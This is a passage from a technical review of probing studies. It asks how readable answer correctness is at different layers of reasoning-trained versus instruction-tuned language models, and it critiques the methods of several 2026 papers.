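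The two Llama probes were trained on very different amounts of data. A set of 1,000 MATH problems yielded 6,259 labelled chunks from the distilled model but at most 1,000 labelled responses from the instruction-tuned model. Chunks from one trace resemble each other, so the real advantage is less than sixfold. But a probe learning 4,096 weights from 1,000 examples may miss a direction that a larger sample would reveal. Testing on final answers alone doesn't remove this advantage, because it doesn't change the training data.

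The two models also produce different text before the final answer, which can affect probe scores. By that point, the distilled model has usually reached several intermediate answers and commented on them, and attention can carry information from those comments to the last token. Three methods that all gave 12 provide different evidence about correctness than four conflicting answers do. The instruction-tuned model's short solution contains fewer such clues. The distilled model could therefore get a better probe score even if both models could distinguish correct from incorrect answers equally well when given the same text.

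The two models also make different mistakes. In the early-stopping experiment, the distilled model solved 88.6% of the MATH test problems, leaving fewer than 60 wrong final answers. The instruction-tuned model presumably fails on many more, including some that a single check would have corrected. AUROC does not depend directly on the share of wrong answers, but it does depend on how hard they are to recognise as wrong.

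Zhang and colleagues' result is also ambiguous because they probed only the last layer. When Cho and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on supplied answers, correctness was most readable at layer 17 of 32. If the signal fades after the middle of this model but persists to the end of the distilled one, AUROC at the last layer would differ greatly even if both models had the same peak AUROC. The result is therefore good evidence that the models differ at the last layer under these conditions, but it doesn't indicate where either signal peaks.

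### Solvability in three matched pairs

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tested three matched pairs of models at several layers, but they predicted whether a problem can be solved rather than whether an answer is correct. Their benchmark contains 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which its creators made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. One variant asks how many licence plates have two different letters and then requires the letters to be the same.

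The researchers sampled 20 tokens from each response and trained linear probes on two labels. The first, "knowledge", is whether the problem is solvable. The second, "verbalization", is whether the model treated the problem as solvable, as judged by another language model that read the response. This judge agreed closely with two human annotators on 100 responses. The table gives the AUROC for the instruction-tuned model, then the reasoning model.

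| Matched pair | Layer | Is the problem solvable? | Does the model treat it as solvable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.655 → 0.728 | 0.844 → 0.902 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 18 of 36 | 0.790 → 0.872 | 0.831 → 0.937 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 36 of 48 | 0.824 → 0.851 | 0.850 → 0.929 |

All six comparisons favour the reasoning model. Across the layers that Xiros and colleagues sampled, the curves for both kinds of model usually peak in the middle or later layers and then level off or decline slightly, but the reasoning models' curves are consistently higher. Reasoning training may therefore raise the whole curve without changing its shape much.

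The identical layers within each pair are weaker evidence than they seem because of how the researchers selected them. When the two labels had different best layers, the researchers chose the one that performed well most consistently within the model family, to make comparisons easier. They report that the differences in performance were minor. But if performance varies little across layers, two models' best layers could be several layers apart and this rule would still assign them the same layer.

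Some of the gain in AUROC may also come from the choice of tokens. For the reasoning models, the table uses only the output after the thinking trace, when the model has already reached a verdict. For an instruction-tuned model, the 20 tokens are spread over the entire solution, including the opening lines. This difference could explain part of the gain for the second label, the model's own verdict. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, that verdict became steadily easier to read during the thinking trace and was most readable in the output. The choice of tokens explains less of the gain for true solvability, which was readable from the start of the thinking trace and declined slightly in the output.

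The probes may also have relied on differences between the prompts. Each problem appeared under several prompts that hinted with varying strength that it might be unsolvable. The most explicit prompt named the type of defect, and the researchers used it only for unsolvable problems. A probe trained on all the prompts could learn that any response to this one belongs to an unsolvable problem. Unsolvable problems make up 78% of the benchmark but 81% of the probes' examples, which suggests that the training data did include these responses. This shortcut was available for both models in each pair, though it may not have helped both equally.

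The smallest gain in the solvability column, 0.027, may be noise. The validation set has roughly 20,000 hidden states, but if the researchers split the data proportionally, these come from only about 240 problems, and hidden states from the same problem are far from independent. The other two gains, 0.073 and 0.082, are less likely to be noise.

Even a clear result for solvability would not settle the question for correctness, because solvability is a property of the problem, not the answer. The two are related on unsolvable problems, though, where a response is correct only if it says the problem can't be solved. Xiros and colleagues measured how strongly the outputs of their two probes correlate on these problems. In every model, the correlation was higher when the model declined to answer than when it made up a solution.

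| Matched pair | Drop in correlation, instruction-tuned | Drop in correlation, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The larger drops in reasoning models suggest that their hidden states differ more between right and wrong responses to unsolvable problems. But the information lies in the match between two quantities, which a single linear probe may be unable to detect. The researchers also did not train a probe to predict whether the response was right.

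### Changes from token to token and layer to layer

Hidden states can also carry information in how they move. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, compared right and wrong responses at every layer without training a probe. If *h*(*t*, *l*) is the hidden state of token *t* after layer *l*, their two measures are

Δtime(*t*, *l*) = ‖*h*(*t*, *l*) − *h*(*t* − 1, *l*)‖

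Δlayer(*t*, *l*) = ‖*h*(*t*, *l*) − *h*(*t*, *l* − 1)‖

The first distance is between the hidden states of neighbouring tokens at the same layer. The second is between the hidden states of neighbouring layers at the same token, which equals the length of the vector that layer *l* adds to the residual stream.

The researchers stretched or compressed every response to a common length and subtracted the average for wrong responses from the average for right ones. The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers and multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects from MMLU-Pro. In Qwen3-0.6B, the reasoning model, the token-to-token changes were larger in right responses over a broad range of higher layers, mostly near the end of the response. The layer-to-layer changes also differed late in the response, but only at a few layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both differences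 were small and spread evenly.

Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come from different developers, and the Llama model is about thirteen times as large, so they are not a matched pair. Raw distances also depend on the typical length of a model's hidden states, so the same relative change can look large in one model and small in another. Furuya and Tanimura partly correct for this with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two group averages by the spread within the groups. On MMLU-Pro, the standardised gap was still larger in Qwen3-0.6B, especially in mathematics and the natural sciences, and was small in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in every subject group.

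To get one number per response, they combine the two measures into the Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition, or StALT:

StALT = average over *t* of Σₗ *W*(*t*, *l*) · Δtime(*t*, *l*)

*W*(*t*, *l*) = exp(Δlayer(*t*, *l*) / τ) / Σₖ exp(Δlayer(*t*, *k*) / τ)

The weights *W* add up to 1 at each token and are largest for the layers that change the hidden state most. The constant τ, normally 1, controls how much larger they are. Furuya and Tanimura then used StALT to predict whether the model's answer was right and compared it with simpler scores. The table shows the AUROC on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. The token-count score is higher for shorter responses.

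| Model | Kind | Token count | StALT | Cosine similarity of neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reasoning | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Reasoning | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, non-reasoning | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
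| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

StALT works better in most of the reasoning models, but in four of those five, counting tokens works about as well or slightly better. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so StALT could partly reflect length. Furuya and Tanimura grouped responses of similar length and found that StALT still predicted correctness within the groups, but they show this only for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, token count reached 0.79, the highest value in the table, so the correctness of its answers is easy to predict, even though StALT largely fails to predict it.

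Using unnormalised distances also affects the weights. If two layers change a hidden state by 100 and 90, and τ = 1, the first layer gets *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of the second. STALT then effectively uses a single layer at each token. The sensitivity test suggests that this happens in the Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, whose AUROC on MATH-500 hardly changed as τ rose from almost 0 to 10. In SmolLM3-3B, AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.44 over the same range, probably because the distances are smaller. The same formula therefore selects layers differently in different models. The selected layer may also be one that adds a long vector whatever the problem.

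Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two hidden states but not their lengths, instead has an AUROC below 0.5 in every reasoning model. Values far below 0.5 are as informative as values far above it, because reversing the score turns an AUROC of 0.36 into one of 0.64. On GSM8K, the AUROCs for the three larger Qwen3 models were 0.16 to 0.19, which become 0.81 to 0.84 when reversed, the same range as StALT. Furuya and Tanimura, however, treat the low AUROCs as a weak result and conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement.

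After this correction, the similarity between neighbouring hidden states seems to relate to correctness in opposite directions in the two kinds of model. It is lower in Qwen3's right answers than in its wrong ones, and higher in Llama's. On MATH-500, it separates right from wrong answers about equally well in Qwen3-4B (0.64 when reversed) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.68). The small differences in Llama's raw distances therefore do not mean that its hidden states contain little information about correctness.

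Furuya and Tanimura also ran a better-controlled comparison on Qwen3-4B. On the whole-number mathematics problems, StALT was higher in the post-trained model with thinking disabled than in the base model, and higher still with thinking enabled. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, StALT was highest with thinking disabled and fell back to the base model's level with thinking enabled, although accuracy improved substantially. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that long stretches of recalling facts dilute the average in the thinking traces.

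This comparison reports average StALT, which mixes two effects. If *p* is the share of right responses, and *S*₊ and *S*₋ are the averages for right and wrong responses, then

average StALT = *p* · *S*₊ + (1 − *p*) · *S*₋

With *S*₊ = 12 and *S*₋ = 10, raising accuracy from 50% to 80% raises the average from 11 to 11.6, even though *S*₊ and *S*₋ stay the same. Furuya and Tanimura found such an effect when they gave Qwen3-4B worked solutions in the prompt. StALT fell within both groups, but the overall average recovered because more answers were right. The rise with thinking enabled therefore doesn't show that right and wrong answers became easier to tell apart.

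### Signals at the end of the response

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, found that the end of the response matters most in reasoning models. They defined eight "personas", roles in problem solving such as the planner, who outlines an approach, the monitor, who tracks progress and confusion, and the arbiter, who commits to an answer. For each persona they prompted the model to adopt the role and then to avoid it, and subtracted the average hidden states:

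*v* = average(adopting the role) − average(avoiding the role)

Projecting each token's hidden state onto *v* shows how strongly the state points in that direction. Herrmann and colleagues summarised the projections with 186 features, including averages for 20 parts of the response, their variability and the value at the final token. They then used these features in a logistic regression to predict whether the model's own answer to an MMLU-Pro question was right. A penalty on the regression's weights pushes most of them to zero, which makes the important features easier to identify.

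| Model | Kind | Largest weight | Final-token features among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | Monitor at the final token (−0.74) | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reasoning | Analyst at the final token (−0.68) | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Reasoning | Variability of the explorer (−0.53) | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | Verifier near the beginning (−0.39) | 0 |

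Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the distilled Qwen model form a matched pair because DeepSeek trained the distilled model from the base version of Qwen2.5-14B. In the distilled model, a strong monitor signal at the last token is associated with wrong answers. Herrmann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model is still checking its reasoning when the response ends.

The length limit offers a simpler explanation. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, far fewer than many reasoning traces need. A trace that hits the limit may stop in the middle of a check, with no answer to mark as correct. The final hidden state would then indicate whether the model had finished. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writes shorter responses and should hit the limit less often, so its final token would be less informative. Repeating the analysis on only the finished responses would test this explanation.

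Layer choice could produce the same contrast. The configuration lists layer 23 for the distilled Qwen model and layer 0 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Herrmann and colleagues chose these layers for steering in an earlier phase that used other personas. If they also read the projections at these layers, the instruction-tuned model's features come from the start of the network. Most finished responses end in the same special token, so layer 0 features at the end of a response would be nearly identical for right and wrong answers.

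The persona labels also add little to the prediction, since eight random directions predicted correctness about as well as the eight persona directions. The features with large weights may therefore show where in a response some signal of correctness is available, without showing that monitoring or analysis produces it.

### A decline in the last layer

*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* compares layers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, a standard instruction-tuned model, on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. Its probes tested for the hierarchical structure of the reasoning, in which one conclusion depends on others. Some probes measured distances in ordinary Euclidean space and others in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Hyperbolic space suits hierarchies because the number of branches in a tree can also grow exponentially with depth.

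In DeepSeek-R1, the Euclidean probes were stable in the early layers but did much worse at the last one. Qwen2.5 showed no such decline, and the hyperbolic probes worked well at all layers. The paper links the decline to compression of the hidden states in the reasoning model's late layers. In the last layer, probes also recovered much more of the structure from selected "thinking tokens" than from an average over all tokens.

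These results concern logical structure, so they don't show where either model encodes the correctness of its answer. But they show why comparing models at a single layer can mislead. If the correctness signal weakened in the same way, Zhang and colleagues' last-layer comparison would underestimate the distilled model's advantage. Any such weakening may have been smaller in their data because they read the token at the end of each chunk instead of averaging over the whole trace.

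### The missing layer sweep

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that trained a correctness probe at every layer of both models in a matched pair, or at every layer of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, though several come close.

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, used hidden states to pick the best of several solutions to a mathematics problem. Their verifier is a small transformer with about 2 million parameters that reads the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mainly with thinking off. On GSM8K, they varied which layer the verifier read and found that correctness was readable across a broad range of layers, usually best in the upper part of the network, though layers close to the last sometimes did as well or better. They also tested with thinking on, but on MATH-500, so that test provides no second layer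 profile to compare with the GSM8K one.

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, ran Qwen3 in both modes and let it pause during a solution to write a question about it. A probe then predicted how often continuations would reach the right answer by combining hidden states from before and after the question, all taken from the last layer. Its Brier score improved from 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.121 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

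*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) probes both Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but only at layer 35 of 36 and for behaviours such as self-correction rather than answer correctness. Two other studies each cover one model from the OLMo-3-7B pair. Wang and colleagues probed the layers of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct for the right option, and Luo and colleagues included its reasoning counterpart, Olmo-3-7B-Think, in their last-layer experiments.

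| Study | Same base or same weights? | Predicts whether the model's own answer is right? | Layers read in both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Last |
| Xiros and colleagues | Yes | No, solvability | Several |
| Furuya and Tanimura, heatmaps | No | Yes, without a probe | All |
| Herrmann and colleagues | One pair | Yes | One per model, at different depths |
| Li and Zhu | Yes | Yes | Full comparison only with thinking off |
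| Luo and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as a success rate | Last |
| *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* | Yes | No, behaviours | Layer 35 of 36 |

### What a fair comparison would require

Comparing a matched pair such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking can show how the effects of two kinds of post-training differ. To isolate the effect of writing a long trace, researchers can run a single Qwen3 hybrid with thinking on and off, since its weights stay the same. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that, with thinking off, the prompt template inserts an empty thinking block and the model responds directly after it. Results from a hybrid may not carry over to ordinary instruction-tuned models, because Qwen's developers trained the hybrids for both modes. They fine-tuned the largest models on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking data, and the smaller ones learned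 both modes from them.

In the hybrid, the empty block comes after the question, so if the prompt is the same up to that point, the hidden states at the end of the question are identical in both modes at every layer. If a probe on those states scores differently with thinking on and off, the difference must come from the labels, for example because thinking leaves a different set of problems unsolved.

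Later in the response, the text differs between thinking and non-thinking modes. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examines every layer of Qwen3-14B at the last input token, with thinking off, because the style of thinking traces would affect the geometry of the hidden states. Using only the input avoids this problem, but to predict whether a particular answer is right, researchers also need the hidden state at the end of the final answer, and both models must write that answer in the same format.

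Direct comparisons can separate the effect of the text from that of the network by having each model read both sets of responses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe on the reasoning model scores 0.84 on that model's own traces, and a probe on the instruction-tuned model scores 0.70 on its own short solutions. If the instruction-tuned model's probe reaches 0.82 on the long traces, most of the gap comes from the text. If it stays at 0.70, the reasoning model's network makes correctness easier for a probe to detect. Measuring each model on each set of responses at every layer would show which explanation applies at which depth.

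Test problems need to be hard enough that both models get many of them wrong. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B answered 88.5% of MATH problems correctly with thinking off and 97.1% with thinking on. On their 485 test problems, that is about 56 wrong answers with thinking off and 14 with thinking on. Under the formula for a probe that performs at chance, the standard errors of the AUROC would be about 0.04 and 0.08, too large to detect a moderate difference. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model, the standard error would be about 0.02, or somewhat more if many answers come from the same problems.

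Sampling many answers to each problem also lets researchers compare right and wrong attempts at it, as Miglani and colleagues did. Researchers should use the same number of labelled answers from each model, on the same problems, with one hidden state per answer. Otherwise the long traces again provide more training data.

Studies should control separately for response length. For Qwen3-14B on MATH, responses averaged 840 tokens with thinking off and 4,611 with thinking on. The token limit has to be high enough for nearly all traces to finish, and researchers should report unfinished traces separately. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* sorts responses into five groups by length and compares the two models within each group. Because thinking and non-thinking responses may hardly overlap in length, a correctness study should also report how well token count alone and the response's words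 alone predict correctness in each model.

Both models should get the same kind of linear probe and the same search over settings at each layer, including the embeddings. An attention probe like those in *Reasoning Theater* could provide a second measurement, with its own profile across layers.

The result should be the difference between two complete curves,

*D*(*d*) = AUROC of the reasoning model at depth *d* − AUROC of the instruction-tuned model at depth *d*

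with an interval around it. If *D* is about 0.05 at every depth, reasoning training has made correctness more readable without moving it. If *D* is negative in the middle layers and positive in the late ones, the signal has shifted towards the end. To check a shift in the peak, researchers can resample the problems a thousand times, retrain the probes and record how far apart the two peaks are each time. If 95% of the differences fall between −15 and +20 percentage points of depth, the experiment has not located a shift, even if both models reach an AUROC of 0.90.

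## What does post-training change across the layers?

Correctness is usually easier to decode from a reasoning model than from an instruction-tuned one, but comparing only those two models cannot explain why. It helps to include the base model that both were trained from. For example, if a probe already works on the base model, neither kind of post-training created the signal.

### Three hypotheses

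According to the creation hypothesis, post-training gives the model a correctness signal that the base model lacked. A base model learns to predict text without feedback on whether its own answers are right, and reinforcement learning on checked answers provides that feedback.

Under the adjustment hypothesis, the base model already encodes whether an answer is correct, and post-training strengthens this signal or moves it to other layers. Pretraining text contains graded exercises, corrections and arguments about who is right, so a model may need to represent correctness to some degree to predict that text.

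Under the text hypothesis, the change comes from what the model writes. The network may be no better at judging answers than before, but it can now use the many checks and verdicts in its long trace.

| Hypothesis | Profile of the base model | Both models read the same text | Gap at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Near chance at every layer | Only the post-trained model rises above chance | Possible |
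| Adjustment | Above chance | The post-trained curve is higher, or its onset or peak moves | Possible |
| Text | Above chance | The two curves coincide | None; it grows as the model writes |

Let *A*(*m*, *t*) be the AUROC at some layer when model *m* reads text *t*. Let *r* be the text that a reasoning model R writes and *i* the text that an instruction-tuned model I writes. The gap between the two models, each reading its own text, then splits into two parts:

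*A*(R, *r*) − *A*(I, *i*) = [*A*(R, *r*) − *A*(I, *r*)] + [*A*(I, *r*) − *A*(I, *i*)]

The first bracket changes only the network, and the second changes only the text. Both can be above zero, so the hypotheses can be partly true at the same time. A gap in the late layers doesn't prove that training changed those layers, because they build on the output of all the earlier ones.

### What the base model encodes before it answers

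*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Four are the base model, a version with further pretraining on mathematics, and an instruction-tuned version of each. The other three are reasoning models. DeepSeek's distilled model and SimpleRL, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, start from the mathematics version. OpenR1, another distilled model, starts from the instruction-tuned mathematics version.

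The probes predicted which answer was right, not whether the model's own answer was. They read the last token at the last layer, so they don't show how the encoding varies across layers. After each problem, the researchers added the item to judge, such as a resident and a house number, between special tokens. They trained the linear probe together with the embeddings of these tokens and a small update to the embedding table. To check that these additions could not solve the task alone, they applied the same procedure to a model with random weights.

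ZebraPuzzle gives clues about who lives in which house, and MuseD requires long chains of syllogisms. For MATH, the probe judged candidate answers to mathematics problems. HaluEval, a set of general knowledge questions, was the control that needs little reasoning. The table covers the true-or-false versions, where guessing scores 50%. The last two columns give the largest improvement over the base model, in percentage points, by any of the other six models.

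| Task | Probe, random weights | Probe, base model | Largest gain, probe | Largest gain, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraPuzzle, easy | 51.2% | 80.7% | 3.7 | 25.3 |
| ZebraPuzzle, hard | 52.2% | 60.3% | 2.1 | 30.1 |
| MuseD, hard | 51.7% | 92.4% | 3.6 | 20.0 |
| MATH | 53.7% | 64.9% | 10.8 | 49.1 |
| HaluEval | 52.3% | 60.0% | 2.4 | 10.8 |

The base model clearly beats the random model on every task, which is evidence against the creation hypothesis for this target. Further training improves the written answers far more than it improves the hidden state at the end of the question.

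Even the small probe gains may overstate the effect of post-training. With 2,000 test questions, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the best of six models could beat the base by two points by chance. The gain on MATH is too large to be chance, but one of the six models had extra mathematics pretraining, which may explain the gain. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, which has no such model, the largest probe gain on MATH was 4.2 points, compared with 57.4 for written answers.

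The contrast between the last two columns exaggerates how much the models' reasoning improved, because post-training taught them to answer in the required form as well as to solve the problems. Llama's written answers on a true-or-false task became 57.4 points more accurate, so the base model cannot have scored more than 42.6%, which is worse than guessing. It must often have failed to give a usable answer.

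### The gain comes while the model writes

Zhang, Li and colleagues then trained probes on increasingly long portions of each response, up to 5,120 tokens. On HaluEval, probe accuracy hardly changed. On ZebraPuzzle and MATH, it rose as the models wrote, and the two distilled models finished highest. On MuseD, probe accuracy was nearly perfect at the start but tended to fall during the response, most in the strong reasoning models.

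To separate the effect of the text from that of the network reading it, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read chains of thought written by the base model, the distilled model and itself. Its probe accuracy tracked the source of the text more closely than its own usual level. Rows of dots, repetitions of the question and reasoning about an unrelated problem did not raise accuracy, so extra computation alone cannot explain the improvement. Probe accuracy on the base model's hidden states also rose when it read chains written by DeepSeek-R1.

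In the equation above, the text bracket is therefore large and the network bracket small. This is the most direct support for the text hypothesis, though only at the last layer. A long chain of thought tends to state its conclusion, so a probe could predict the right answer by detecting that conclusion. The experiment shows that the text brings the answer into the hidden state, but not how well either network can distinguish a correct conclusion from a mistaken one.

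Another analysis relates more directly to the correctness of the model's own answer. The researchers took the probability that the probe gave to the right option and measured how well it separated questions the model answered correctly from those it got wrong. This method requires knowing the right option, so it could not serve as an error detector. The table gives the AUROC before and after the chain of thought, on the hard versions of the puzzles and on MATH.

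| Task | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| MuseD, true or false | 0.57 → 0.85 | 0.53 → 0.88 |
| MuseD, multiple choice | 0.57 → 0.78 | 0.57 → 0.78 |
| ZebraPuzzle, true or false | 0.55 → 0.86 | 0.51 → 0.62 |
| ZebraPuzzle, multiple choice | 0.61 → 0.94 | 0.60 → 0.76 |
| MATH, true or false | 0.59 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.90 |
| MATH, multiple choice | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.46 → 0.85 |

The hidden state before the response is a weak predictor of whether either model will answer correctly. The hidden state after the response is much more predictive in both models, with no consistent advantage for the distilled model. The distilled model's low values on ZebraPuzzle may come from the 5,120-token limit, which would cut off many of its long traces before they reached a conclusion. The two models also come from different base models, one general and one for mathematics.

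### Instruction tuning and the model's reply

In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families on five yes-or-no tasks. In one, the model decides whether "Ali is Wei's child" is plausible if Ali is 35 years older than Wei. At every layer, one linear probe predicted the correct judgement from the average hidden state of the text being judged, and another from that of the model's reply.

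Averaged over tasks and models, probes on the input peaked around layer 15 and probes on the reply around layer 17. Representations of the reply held substantially more information about the right judgement in instruction-tuned models than in their base models, while representations of the input changed comparatively little. Waldis and colleagues connect this to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that post-training shapes how a model expresses the information it encodes, not which information it encodes.

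The base model encodes almost as much about the text it judges as the instruction-tuned model does, which is again evidence against the idea that post-training creates the correctness signal. The result for the reply is harder to interpret because the reply is only "yes" or "no". A probe that recognises this word will predict the right judgement exactly as often as the model gives it. If instruction tuning makes the model answer more accurately, the probe score on the reply will rise even if nothing else in the hidden states has changed.

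Two of their findings suggest that the probes partly do this. Across models and tasks, the information in the reply correlates strongly with the model's accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.62), while the information in the input does not (−0.15). The probe's predictions on the reply also match the model's actual answers best in the early layers, where the embedding of the answer word has had the least processing. So the gain in the reply may be an extreme case of the text hypothesis, in which the useful text is one word long.

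Waldis and colleagues also blocked attention to the instruction in the prompt. Blocking it for all later tokens lowered both the model's accuracy and the information in the reply, but blocking it only for the input text had little effect. These results show how an instruction acts within one prompt, but not which weights instruction tuning changed.

### Similar statements, different questions

Hidden states can also be compared across models without a probe. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) gave base and reasoning models questions, such as "What is medical code 57.95?", and statements containing the answers, then measured the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states at each layer. The similarity stayed high for statements, but the hidden states diverged for questions. Zhang et al. conclude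 that post-training mainly changes how a model processes a question and leaves its representation of facts intact.

For correctness, high similarity is weak evidence that nothing changed. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, whereas Cho and colleagues found that correctness takes up only a handful of directions. Suppose a hidden state has length 1 and training adds a perpendicular component of length 0.1. The similarity between the old and new states is

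1 / √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

If that component points one way for true statements and the opposite way for false ones, a linear probe's accuracy could rise from chance to near perfect while the similarity stays at 0.995. So the layer comparison doesn't rule out that training created a correctness signal.

A prompting experiment by Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues provides more direct evidence about the text hypothesis, although it measured answers, not hidden states. When DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model, answered questions about medical codes directly, it was 23.7 points less accurate than DeepSeek-R1. When both models first had to work through the hierarchy of codes, from chapter to section to procedure, the gap shrank to 7.5 points. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so most of the original gap came from what DeepSeek-V3 wrote before answering.

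### Early and late steps in Llama-3.1-8B

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the base, instruction-tuned and distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B at every layer. The researchers prompted each model to start its steps with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, then read the hidden state just before each label and just before the final answer. They compared the three versions only on how well a probe could identify the step, and their correctness results come only from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

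On GSM8K, two predictors estimated whether this model's final answer would be right. The late-step predictor used the hidden state just before the answer and its change since the last step. The early-step predictor used the change from step 1 to step 2.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Late steps, average over layers | 0.83 |
| Late steps, best layer (29 of 32) | 0.87 |
| Hidden state before the answer only, average over layers | 0.81 |
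| Early steps, average over layers | 0.63 |
| Number of steps only | 0.65 |

The position in the solution affects AUROC far more than the layer does. For late steps, the best layer's AUROC is only 0.04 above the average of all layers. Layer 29 was best with one random seed, but over three seeds the best was layer 21, with an average AUROC of 0.85 that varied by about 0.04. The peak could therefore lie at two thirds or nine tenths of the model's depth.

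Early steps predict the outcome about as well as the number of steps does. By the last step, the model has written out its calculation, including any mistake, so AUROC rises from 0.63 to 0.83 within a single model, as the text hypothesis predicts. Length does not explain the late signal, because AUROC was still 0.85 after Sun and colleagues balanced right and wrong solutions for length. Format seems to matter more, since the same predictor reached only 0.60 on GSM8K solutions that the model wrote without the prescribed steps.

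In the three-way comparison, probes that identified the step in one version of Llama usually worked on the others with more than 90% accuracy, so the base model already has this step structure. Distillation mainly affected the end of the reasoning. A probe at layer 0 detected that the final answer came next with over 99% accuracy in the distilled model, compared with 93% in the base model and 80% in the instruction-tuned one. Steps 3 to 5 became slightly harder to identify.

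Sun and colleagues interpret this as the distilled model moving towards termination at earlier layers. However, a hidden state at layer 0 contains little beyond the token itself, so the distilled model may instead be writing a characteristic token before its final answer. Both explanations concern when the reasoning ends. The paper gives no correctness profile for the base or distilled model, so it cannot show whether distillation also moved the correctness signal.

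### A wrong preference in the middle layers

*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that training changes the layers themselves. It covers 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and finds that the middle layers often favour the wrong answer before the late layers correct it. The paper is by a single independent researcher, so replication by others would be especially valuable.

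The main test set contains 278 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ only in an element such as a negation, which reverses the right answer. Deng used the logit lens to compare the same two answer words at each layer *l*:

margin(*l*) = logit of the first word − logit of the second word

*D*(*l*) = margin(*l*) in prompt *a* − margin(*l*) in prompt *b*

Subtracting one margin from the other cancels any general preference for one of the words. The sign of *D* at the last layer gives the model's decision. If *D* were +6 at the last layer but −0.5 at layer 15, layer 15 would favour the opposite answers, and the dip would be 0.5. Deng records the deepest dip between 25% and 90% of the model's depth. Since the models got at least 97% of the pairs right, a layer that favours the opposite answers nearly always favours the wrong ones.

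The logit lens can misread middle layers, so the paper adds a transplantation test. It copies a middle-layer hidden state into a neutral prompt and lets the model continue from there. If the state favours the wrong answer, the model should tend to produce that answer, and it did. For Llama-3, however, the lens gave a dip of 0.72 and the transplant only 0.023, so the table uses the transplant measure. A positive value means the dip is deeper in the instruction-tuned model than in its base.

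| Model | Change in dip | Paired *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

The increase in the larger Qwen2.5 models is far larger than chance would explain, but the evidence for the decrease in Llama-3-8B, which Deng calls a significant reversal, is much weaker. If no pair differed, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one *t* value this large about 18% of the time. The safer conclusion is that instruction tuning deepened the dip in Qwen2.5 and, to a lesser extent, in Mistral, and had little effect in Llama.

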